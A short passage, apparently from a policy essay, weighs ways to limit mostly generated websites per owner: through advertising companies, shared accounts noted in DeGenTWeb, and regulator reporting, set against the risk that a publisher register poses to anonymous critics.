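Advertising companies are better placed to apply one limit to all the sites an owner runs, because they pay the owners. They could do this through shared accounts like those that linked some mostly generated websites in *DeGenTWeb*. A regulator could require several platforms to report their counts, but it could add them up by owner only if the platforms identified publishers in the same way. A shared register of publishers could do more harm to anonymous writers, including those who criticise their governments, than the pages it was meant to limit.
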